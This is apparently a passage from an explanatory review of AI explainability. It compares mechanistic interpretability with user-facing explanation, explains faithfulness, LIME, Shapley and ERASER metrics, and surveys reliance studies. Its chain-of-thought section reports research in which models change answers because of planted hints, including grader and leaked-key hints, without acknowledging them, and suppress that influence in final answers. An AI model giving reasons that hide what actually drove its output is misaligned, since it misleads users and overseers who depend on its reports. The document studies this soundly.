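The council developer's experiment with the family components is mechanistic in the strictest of these senses, because switching them off tests whether they have a causal effect. A probe which showed only that the model represents kinship would describe its internals without showing a cause, and LIME scores would count as mechanistic only if the term covered the whole field. None of the four meanings specifies an audience. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's own definition does mention people, since it describes mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms",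 but in practice those people have to know what an attention head is.

The two technical communities have since moved closer together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) wrote that their earlier clash had led to a productive dialogue and blurred the boundary between them. Probing, which is much older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", now often counts as mechanistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey co-authored by Saphra, reports that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the mechanistic label, while the field's scope and standards are still changing. The survey is organised around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Its main applications are editing a model's knowledge, steering its behaviour and monitoring it, which are jobs for developers and safety teams. The convergence has connected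 two groups that study the insides of networks, but it has done much less to connect either group with researchers who study caseworkers.

### How the two programmes compare

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Explanation for users and affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | A network's components and their interactions | An output or a pattern of outputs, with whatever bears on it, including rules and data outside the model |
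| Audience | Researchers and developers | People who must act on a decision, usually without technical training |
| Test of success | Interventions on the network have the predicted effects | The audience understands something it needed to know, and can use it |
| Access needed | Weights and activations | Often only inputs and outputs |

Explanation and technical interpretability differ more in their tests of success than in their methods. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that existing measures largely assess how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour or generalises across inputs, not how effectively it is communicated. One alternative is simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. (Lipton used the same word for a model simple enough to step through by hand.) For example, a good explanation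 of the council's model would let a caseworker predict its recommendation for a tenant who rents from an uncle. To save money, some researchers use a language model in place of the person, but it can make predictions without using the explanation, so its correct predictions don't show that the explanation helped.

Technical researchers also have to decide what they are testing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it hard to conclude how well the technique works. They assess separately whether people can make sense of the features,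 whether the features reflect the model's actual mechanisms, and whether they are useful for changing its behaviour; a feature could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

The difference in access is less clear-cut than in the table. Inputs and outputs are enough for many explanations, though not for studying internal mechanisms. Calderon and Reichart nevertheless class about 80% of interpretability papers outside NLP as using model-specific methods, which they say require access to the model. The figure is high partly because it includes written explanations, which anyone can request from a commercial chatbot.

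### What researchers outside NLP have used

Calderon and Reichart tried to measure what different groups want from these methods by counting what they publish. They retrieved 14,676 papers from the past decade through an academic search engine. They then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select 2,009 relevant papers from their titles and abstracts and label each by research field and type of method. One of the two labelled a random sample of 100 by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the model's labels on every property. This is reassuring about the labelling, though the check relied on one person, who had helped define the categories.

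Mechanistic methods, which study a model's internal components, were rare outside NLP. Among papers from 2023 and 2024, they accounted for 10.6% of NLP papers that did not use large language models and 15.2% of those that did, compared with 2.5% and 2.6% outside NLP. Written explanations were more common outside NLP, where they appeared in 48.7% of papers that used large language models and 6.2% of those that did not. Calderon and Reichart state in their introduction that nearly half of the papers outside NLP used written explanations, but that figure covers only papers with large language models. Such papers made up 18.2% of the outside total in 2023 and 50.7% in 2024, so the share of all outside papers with written explanations over the two years must be between 14% and 28%.

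Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about their internals. That is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. They also attribute the pattern to outsiders choosing methods with convenient software, and say that many do so for the wrong reason, familiarity. Outsiders do look inside models when it helps with their own questions. Neuroscience is an exception to the pattern, with 64% of its papers using probing, because researchers there compare a model's internal states with brain activity. Researchers who publish outside NLP are also a poor stand-in for lay users, since a psychiatrist who publishes on language models has more in common with the council's developer than with its caseworker.

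In a later database search, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such searches miss blog posts and mechanistic work published under another name. The 138 studies of sparse autoencoders suggest that research on internal components has grown quickly within NLP, but neither count measures its uptake outside the field.

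### Two hard cases

Some tools show users a model's internal features. Ziems and colleagues describe one that reads a chatbot's internal representation of the user, including demographic traits, and displays it on a dashboard. Suppose the council offered applicants something similar, and the refused applicant saw "female, 40 to 50, low income, lives with family". This would count as an explanation under Calderon and Reichart's definition, because it communicates a finding about the model's internals in terms she can understand. But it doesn't show why the model recommended refusal, since a model can represent a fact without using it for a particular output, as Calderon and Reichart warn about probing. The dashboard would be most useful for showing her how the model represents her, and she could at least object if it had her age wrong.

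The labels on such a display can also mislead, because researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, and its effect on the output may be different. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an automated agent that describes both, by probing a feature with short texts and by intervening on it to see what changes. Among features with two reliable descriptions, the meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. A feature that the council's screen labels "family" might, when active, push the model towards writing about household bills. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity, so another analysis of the same network could put different labels on the screen. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes clear that how such features relate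 to human concepts is still an open question. A researcher can keep these limits in mind when reading a label, but an applicant will probably take the word "family" at face value.

A plain-language summary of a circuit is harder to classify. The developer might write: "One group of components detects mentions of relatives. It passes the information to another group, which raises the score for 'refuse'." The caseworker could understand this and still not know whether to follow the recommendation. A different summary of the same circuit might read: "The model recommended refusal because the applicant pays her sister. It would have recommended an award if she paid a landlord the same amount. Our rules treat the two alike when there is a written agreement." This version names one cause, supplies the foil, and adds a fact about the council's rules that could not have come from studying the network.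 By Miller's standard, it is an explanation for the caseworker, whereas the first summary only describes causes to her. For a new developer, the first summary may be the better explanation because it identifies which components to examine.

A technical finding therefore becomes an explanation when somebody chooses its content to answer a particular person's question. Plain wording alone does not make a finding an explanation, and an explanation can use internal evidence.

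### Are they two stages of one process?

The hard cases suggest an objection to the whole distinction. If the developer's circuit can become the caseworker's explanation, then perhaps interpretability research and human-centred research are parts of the same job, with the first finding the causes and the second putting them into words. Miller's own account supports this, since he describes identifying causes as one part of explaining. *Explainable AI* (2017), an earlier paper he wrote with colleagues, calls the attribution of causes necessary for providing explanations. Calderon and Reichart include the extraction of insights in their definition of an explanation. Psychological studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite suggest that people prefer explanations that include the causal mechanism behind an event. On this view, it makes sense to finish the science first and work on communication afterwards.

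Miller argues that to explain why one thing happened and not another, one needs only the difference between the two cases, which can be found without knowing all the causes. He imagines a program that identifies spiders, beetles and other arthropods in pictures. Asked why it called something a beetle and not a spider, it can answer that the animal has six legs, without mentioning eyes or wings. The person's question also shows which part of the system they don't understand. A team that starts from the caseworker's question might therefore need only a few dozen altered applications, without identifying a circuit, while a team that starts from the network might spend a year studying components that are irrelevant to anyone's question. Some answers aren't in the computation at all. When the user in Miller's example objects that an octopus has eight legs, like a spider, the program replies that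 its function is only to classify arthropods.

Mechanistic researchers also have aims other than explaining models to lay people. A researcher who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model succeeds once the knowledge is gone, whether or not any user hears about it, so describing this work as an unfinished explanation would misrepresent it.

Still, the objection is right that every true explanation of an output depends on some true finding about its causes, and those causes are harder to find in language models than Miller expected for AI in general. He wrote in 2017 that attributing causes was often the easiest part of the problem, because the underlying models made the causes explicit and accessible. A planning program can list the rules it applied, but the developer of the council's language model may need weeks to learn whether the word "sister" or the missing word "rent" produced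 the refusal.

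## Faithful and plausible explanations

A language model can give a convincing reason for a refusal whether or not that reason influenced the refusal. Researchers therefore judge an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility separately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

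### Four combinations in the housing-benefit case

Suppose the developer has now confirmed that the council's model recommended refusal because the applicant wrote "staying with my sister" instead of "renting a room from my sister", and that nothing else in her statement makes much difference.

| | Plausible to the caseworker | Implausible to the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The model recommends refusal for 'staying with my sister' and an award for 'renting a room from my sister'." | "The refusal turned on the word 'staying'." |
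| **Unfaithful** | "The applicant moved in in March but signed the agreement in April, so it does not cover the whole period." | "The refusal turned on the words 'warehouse' and 'March'." |

The explanation about the gap between March and April is the most harmful. It refers to real details in the file and reads like a careful colleague's work, so the caseworker may confirm the refusal. The applicant may then spend a week collecting proof of what she paid in March, which would not change the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

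The explanation about "warehouse" is just as false but less harmful, because the caseworker will probably ignore it. She may also ignore the true explanation about "staying", since no colleague would decide a claim based on that word. Showing her the two phrases side by side makes the same finding believable.

Herrera separates faithfulness and plausibility from truthfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the facts or the source text. The council's model might process the claim as if the applicant paid nothing for her room, even though she pays rent. The explanation "Refused because she owes no rent" would then be faithful to the model's reasoning but untrue.

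### Why asking people is not enough

When caseworkers rate whether an explanation looks right, their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparing the words an explanation highlights with words that people have marked has the same weakness, since people mark what ought to matter. Caseworkers would mark "signed an agreement", and a method that highlighted this phrase would score well even though the model did not use it.

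An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject more of the wrong outputs, and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

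People can still help test faithfulness by predicting the model's output instead of rating the explanation, as in tests of simulatability. A caseworker who believed the explanation about March and April would predict an award for an applicant who had signed on the day she moved in with her sister. The model would refuse that applicant too, so the explanation would fail the test.

### How LIME and Shapley values assign scores

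An example using only the words "staying" and "sister" shows where feature-attribution scores come from. The developer deletes one or both from the statement and records the probability of "refuse" each time. The numbers are invented.

| Words left in the statement | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "staying" only | 0.20 |
| "sister" only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. One adds the words in every possible order, notes how much the output changes when each word arrives, and averages the changes. If "staying" comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.20, and "sister" then raises it to 0.90. If "sister" comes first, it lowers the output from 0.10 to 0.05, and "staying" then raises it to 0.90. The averages are

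$$\phi_{\text{staying}} = \frac{(0.20-0.10)+(0.90-0.05)}{2} = 0.475$$

$$\phi_{\text{sister}} = \frac{(0.05-0.10)+(0.90-0.20)}{2} = 0.325$$

The two scores add up to 0.80, which is the difference between the output with both words (0.90) and the output with neither (0.10). Shapley values always add up to this difference, which is one of their attractions. The sum measures the change from one particular starting point, so it does not mean that the two words explain 80% of the decision.

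The scores also do not show how the words interact. A caseworker who read them as separate contributions would expect the output to fall to 0.575 without "sister", but it falls to 0.20. On their own, "staying" adds 0.10 and "sister" subtracts 0.05, so if their effects added up, the output with both would be 0.15. The remaining 0.75 comes from the combination, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each word. For the council, this interaction is the important part of the finding, because neither word is a problem by itself. Heat-maps rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption but do not endorse.

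For a text of $n$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any group of words that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ remain. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The applicant's statement has 32 words, so an exact calculation would need about 4.3 billion versions of it. SHAP and similar tools estimate the scores from a much smaller number.

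LIME, as described earlier, fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the text. With two words, the simple model is

$$\hat f(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$$

where $z_1$ is 1 if "staying" is present and 0 if it is missing, and $z_2$ does the same for "sister". LIME chooses the weights $w$ that make the squared errors as small as possible, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The scores for the two words are $w_1$ and $w_2$.

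If all four copies count equally, the scores are 0.475 and 0.325, the same as the Shapley values. The simple model would still miss every output by 0.1875, predicting 0.71 for the full statement where the real model gave 0.90. If each deleted word halves the weight of a copy, the scores become 0.60 and 0.45. Either weighting is defensible, and the caseworker would not learn which one the software used. LIME draws its copies at random for longer texts, so even two runs with the same settings can give different scores.

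### Testing highlighted words by deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offered a way to test such scores without asking anyone's opinion. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews and questions about medical trials, in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Its two measures of faithfulness ask what happens when the model loses the highlighted words, and when it has nothing else. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer $j$ on the full text $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, then

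$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose the screen highlights "staying with my sister". The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 on the full statement, 0.35 without the highlighted words, and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model relied heavily on the phrase. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the phrase alone nearly reproduces the output. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

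Highlighting the entire statement would score well on both measures but would not help anyone, so the number of highlighted words has to be fixed. DeYoung and colleagues either set it to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

One objection is that deletion produces text unlike the model's normal input. Without the highlighted phrase, the applicant's second sentence is "Since then I have been." The probability of refusal may have dropped because the phrase had been contributing to the refusal, or because the sentence is now broken. There are several replies to this objection, but none fully resolves it.

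One way to test whether a highlight is faithful is to compare the effect of deleting the highlighted words with the effect of deleting random ones. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random words alongside those for each method, and a highlight that does no better than chance fails this test. But random words are often "the" or "a", and deleting those damages a sentence less than deleting its verb.

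Another option is to retrain the model on texts with gaps, so that such texts are no longer unusual input. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method called ROAR, which retrains the model for each fraction of words removed, but they kept the original model. Retraining shows whether the deleted words carried information that a model could use. It reveals less about the council's refusal, because a different model made that decision.

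A developer can also replace the phrase with another that reads naturally, such as "renting a room from my sister". This keeps the sentence intact, but the new phrase has its own meaning, so the result reflects the contrast between the two phrases rather than the importance of the original. That may not be a drawback because, as Miller argued, people usually want a contrast explained.

A system can select a passage first and pass only that passage to a second model, which makes the decision. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, because we know which words the second model received. This does not explain why the first model selected them. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting any claim of built-in interpretability without evidence, and would test these systems in the same way as others.

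### When attribution methods disagree

Different methods can give the same word very different scores. The four outputs in the "staying" and "sister" example are enough to show it.

| How the method scores a word | "staying" | "sister" |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to a statement with neither word | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| LIME, with each deletion halving a copy's weight | 0.60 | 0.45 |
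| Delete it from the full statement | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On a coloured screen, one method would show "sister" counting slightly against refusal, and another would show it counting strongly for refusal. The methods differ because they measure different things, and none of them is wrong about the model. The applicant wants to know what would have happened if she had not written the word, and the last row comes closest to measuring that. A caseworker who sees only the colours has to guess what they measure.

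DeYoung and colleagues found disagreement on a real model. They used the same network to score the words of film reviews with its attention weights; with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word; and with LIME. The first column below shows how well the scores agreed with passages that people marked.

| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
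|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention matched people's choices best but had the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, though it was barely closer to people's choices than random scores were. A developer who selected a method by its agreement with people would have chosen the one whose highlights influenced the output least. The two measures of faithfulness also rank gradients and attention differently, with gradients ahead on comprehensiveness and behind on sufficiency. On the medical-trial questions, where the model itself performed poorly, gradients had higher comprehensiveness than LIME (0.046 against 0.006).

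Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers would always find cases where an explanation method fails. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or kind of input. The council could do this by running deletion tests on a few hundred of its own files. It might find that highlights are fairly faithful for short statements and much less so for long ones, and then show them only for short ones.

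### Whether reasoning traces mention what changed the answer

Explanations in ordinary language seem to avoid the problems of coloured words, but they show readers how a model reasoned only if the text describes that reasoning. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, favour them because readers can follow them without the specialist knowledge that LIME and Shapley scores require. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training a separate component on human-written explanations does not guarantee that its output is faithful.

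A reasoning trace is more likely to be a faithful explanation, because the answer can depend on it. Many researchers assume that traces are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

The most common test plants a hint. In the council's case it would go like this:

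1. Run the model on a set of files and record its recommendations.
2. Add a line to each file, such as "A senior colleague thinks this claim should be refused", and run the model again.
3. Keep the files where the recommendation changed from "award" to "refuse".
4. Count how many of those traces mention the colleague's view as a reason.

The two runs differ only in the added line, so that line presumably caused the change, and a trace that doesn't mention it omits something that mattered.

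Turpin and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to reasoning tasks, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in the traces. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes the usual reading of such work, but accepts that the experiment ruled out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

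Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a caseworker should not take a long trace as a sign of faithfulness.

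Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 four-option questions on academic subjects, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models changed to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with written hints, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) across models and was not strongly related to model size.

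These figures are far higher than Anthropic's, but they may not reflect a real improvement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4% of the traces faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The gap between classifiers depended heavily on the type of hint.

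| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Much of the disagreement between classifiers is over whether mentioning a hint is enough. For example, a trace may mention that a professor favours option B, then argue for B on other grounds. The search counts the mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 looks for signs that the answer depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one classifier and seventh with another. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the judge's instructions.

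However, the design can also overcount unfaithful traces, because each question was run only once without a hint and once with each hint. A model that is unsure between options may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, and about a third of random changes would land on the hinted option. The study counts the traces in those cases as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though it had no influence on the answer.

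Users may see less of a model's reasoning than researchers do. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models systematically suppress the information, but keyword counts can't support so strong a claim, since a short answer wouldn't be expected to repeat the trace. The omission still matters to a caseworker who sees only the final answer.

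In real use, the cues that influence a model's answer are seldom a sentence attached to the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. A cue to the user's own leaning appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and took the form of either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning trace included a decision to tailor the answer to that leaning, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

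All 15 models recorded a decision to follow the cue less often when it came through a tool or when they had to infer the leaning. The share of answers that followed the cue with no record of the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed that gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed because the traces disclosed less about the user's own message.

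The size of the problem is harder to judge because each scenario came with two opposite leanings. A model that ignored the cues could therefore match some of them by chance, and the controls may not have removed every such case. The comparison between cues from tools and cues in messages is more reliable because their wording was identical. A council's agent might therefore be more likely to act on an email about the housing budget without leaving a record of the decision if it looked up the email itself than if the caseworker had typed the same words.

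Checking whether a trace mentions a hint may also be too narrow a test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues instead found unfaithful traces without planting anything, by looking for contradictions, such as a model answering "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" with a reasoned trace each time. At least one of those answers must rest on something other than the comparison its trace describes.

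### When the model needs its trace

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) mainly argues that a model doesn't need to write out a hint that is simple enough to use without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, recommends treating a chain-of-thought (CoT) trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. On that view, the trace should contain the reasoning when the task is too hard to do without writing it out.

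To test this, METR replaced Anthropic's multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that guessing would rarely work. It kept problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as an email that says the target is four more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR also measured whether each model could solve the clue without writing anything. All the clues copied from Anthropic's study were easy enough to solve this way.

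METR found three plausibly unfaithful traces among 21,272 runs in which the model needed a trace to solve the clue, and it was unsure of those three. This count depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passed if it contained every major step of the reasoning or mentioned the clue. In one example METR invented, a model falsely claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then works through the rest of the clue correctly, and the trace passes. When METR checked only whether traces mentioned the clue, the traces were unreliable even for difficult clues.

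METR also had to write what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because they often didn't otherwise. That prompt may have made the models more likely to mention using them. The result is still strong evidence that models write out their reasoning when they depend on it, but much weaker evidence that their explanations include where that reasoning came from.

A different kind of experiment supports the idea that models depend more on their written reasoning when questions are harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, falsified one step of its reasoning trace, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the written step had not determined the result. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, the false step led to a wrong answer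 in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (the easiest questions), 22.3% on general knowledge questions, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

The three percentages are not strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school mathematics and statements in the other tasks. They ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error, and attribute nearly all of the difference to difficulty. But their results suggest that the kind of error also matters. On multistep arithmetic, false numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases, compared with less than 25% for false statements. The pattern also appeared in a second small model, but was weaker in a third that had been trained for reasoning. Even a trace that affects the answer may leave out other things that affected it.

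This work suggests that the council can trust traces more on complicated claims than on simple ones. A claim with three changes of income and a part-week of rent needs arithmetic, and a trace that contains the arithmetic probably shows how the model reached its figure. The sister's case needs no arithmetic, and a model can classify a 32-word statement without writing anything, so its trace could give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. The influences that most worry an applicant are often just as simple, such as a turn of phrase or a foreign name, and they can change the outcome of a complicated claim as easily as a short one. METR's reassurance does not cover these influences, because a name can affect a model's output without any written reasoning.

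A faithful trace does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right, although answers tended to be less certain when they depended on steps other than the ones they should have followed from. A caseworker with an accurate account of why the model recommended refusal would still have to work out whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

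## When an explanation helps a user

Suppose a council caseworker has about ten minutes to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. An explanation helps her if she makes better decisions with it than without it. She may like an explanation that doesn't help her, and an explanation can be faithful to the model without helping her. Researchers measure help in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

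### What counts as help

Appropriate reliance, the aim of the council's experiment with caseworkers, can fail in two ways. People overrely on a system when they accept its wrong outputs, and underrely on it when they reject its correct ones. To measure reliance, researchers need outputs that they already know to be right or wrong. They then count two shares: $a$, the share of correct outputs that people accept, and $b$, the share of wrong outputs that people accept. If the system is right in a share $p$ of cases, and there are only two possible decisions, the share of right decisions is

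$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose the council tests an explanation on 1,000 old files, and the model's recommendation is right for 800 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 800) | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 200) | 80 (40%) | 100 (50%) |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 760 | 820 |

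The explanation makes caseworkers accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong recommendations. They are no better at telling the two apart, but they make more right decisions because most of the recommendations are right. They also accept twenty more wrong recommendations, some of which are refusals. If the model were right on only half the files, the same change would leave their accuracy at 70%.

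Complementary performance means that a person and a system together do better than either would alone. If unaided caseworkers decide 700 of these files correctly, caseworkers who see the model's recommendations without an explanation do better (760) but still worse than the model alone (800). The combination beats both only when caseworkers also see the explanation. A council that compared 760 only with its old results would see an improvement, although it would have made fewer mistakes by following every recommendation.

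Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs, which is different from how well it helps them make decisions. A researcher could ask a caseworker to predict the model's recommendations for ten new files, show her an explanation, and then ask about ten more. If she gets six right before and nine after, and the two sets are equally hard, the explanation has probably taught her something about the model. But it may not have improved her decisions. She might now know that the model will refuse a tenant who rents from an uncle, and still be unsure whether the rules entitle him to benefit. Conversely, a link to the signed agreement would help her decide the sister's case correctly but teach her little about what the model will do next.

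Many studies instead ask people to rate a statement such as "I trust the AI system's outputs" from 1 to 7. This rating measures a general attitude rather than reliance on particular outputs. Two caseworkers could both answer 5 even if one accepts nearly all the correct recommendations and few of the wrong ones, while the other accepts half of each. The rating also can't show whether a caseworker and the model do better together than either does alone, or whether the caseworker could predict the model's next recommendation.

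*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes two studies that give evidence of this gap. In a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw each answer by itself rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the system's confidence brought people's trust closer to what the system deserved but did not make their decisions more accurate.

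### Early experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early test of complementary performance. Participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Participants and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was correct.

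*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks where people made decisions, as caseworkers do, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two also tended to help when the people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI did better. The finding is about combining people with AI in general, not about explanations in particular, but it means a council can't assume that a person using a model will do better than either would alone.

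Many systems in this older research gave explanations as highlighted words or scores. Language models write explanations in fluent prose, and the recent experiments test whether that changes how much explanations help users.

### Sources, contradictions and missing steps

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used a language model's answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

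Sources did better, reducing overreliance on incorrect answers and increasing appropriate reliance on correct ones. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A council could apply this finding by running each application several times and warning the caseworker when the recommendations differ, since a model can give different answers to the same input. General knowledge questions are a favourable case for sources because a web page often answers them. For the housing application, the nearest equivalents are the signed agreement and the paragraph of the rules that covers rent owed to relatives.

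Readers can use an inconsistency only if they notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Each of 800 participants saw one example and was asked whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

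| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about a third of the contradictions and inventions, although the first question told them to look for errors. They also missed most of the omitted steps. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know what should have been there. In the housing case, the trace might read: "The applicant lives with her sister and contributes to household costs, so she has no rent liability." It could pass a quick reading, but it leaves out the signed agreement, which the caseworker would have to think of herself.

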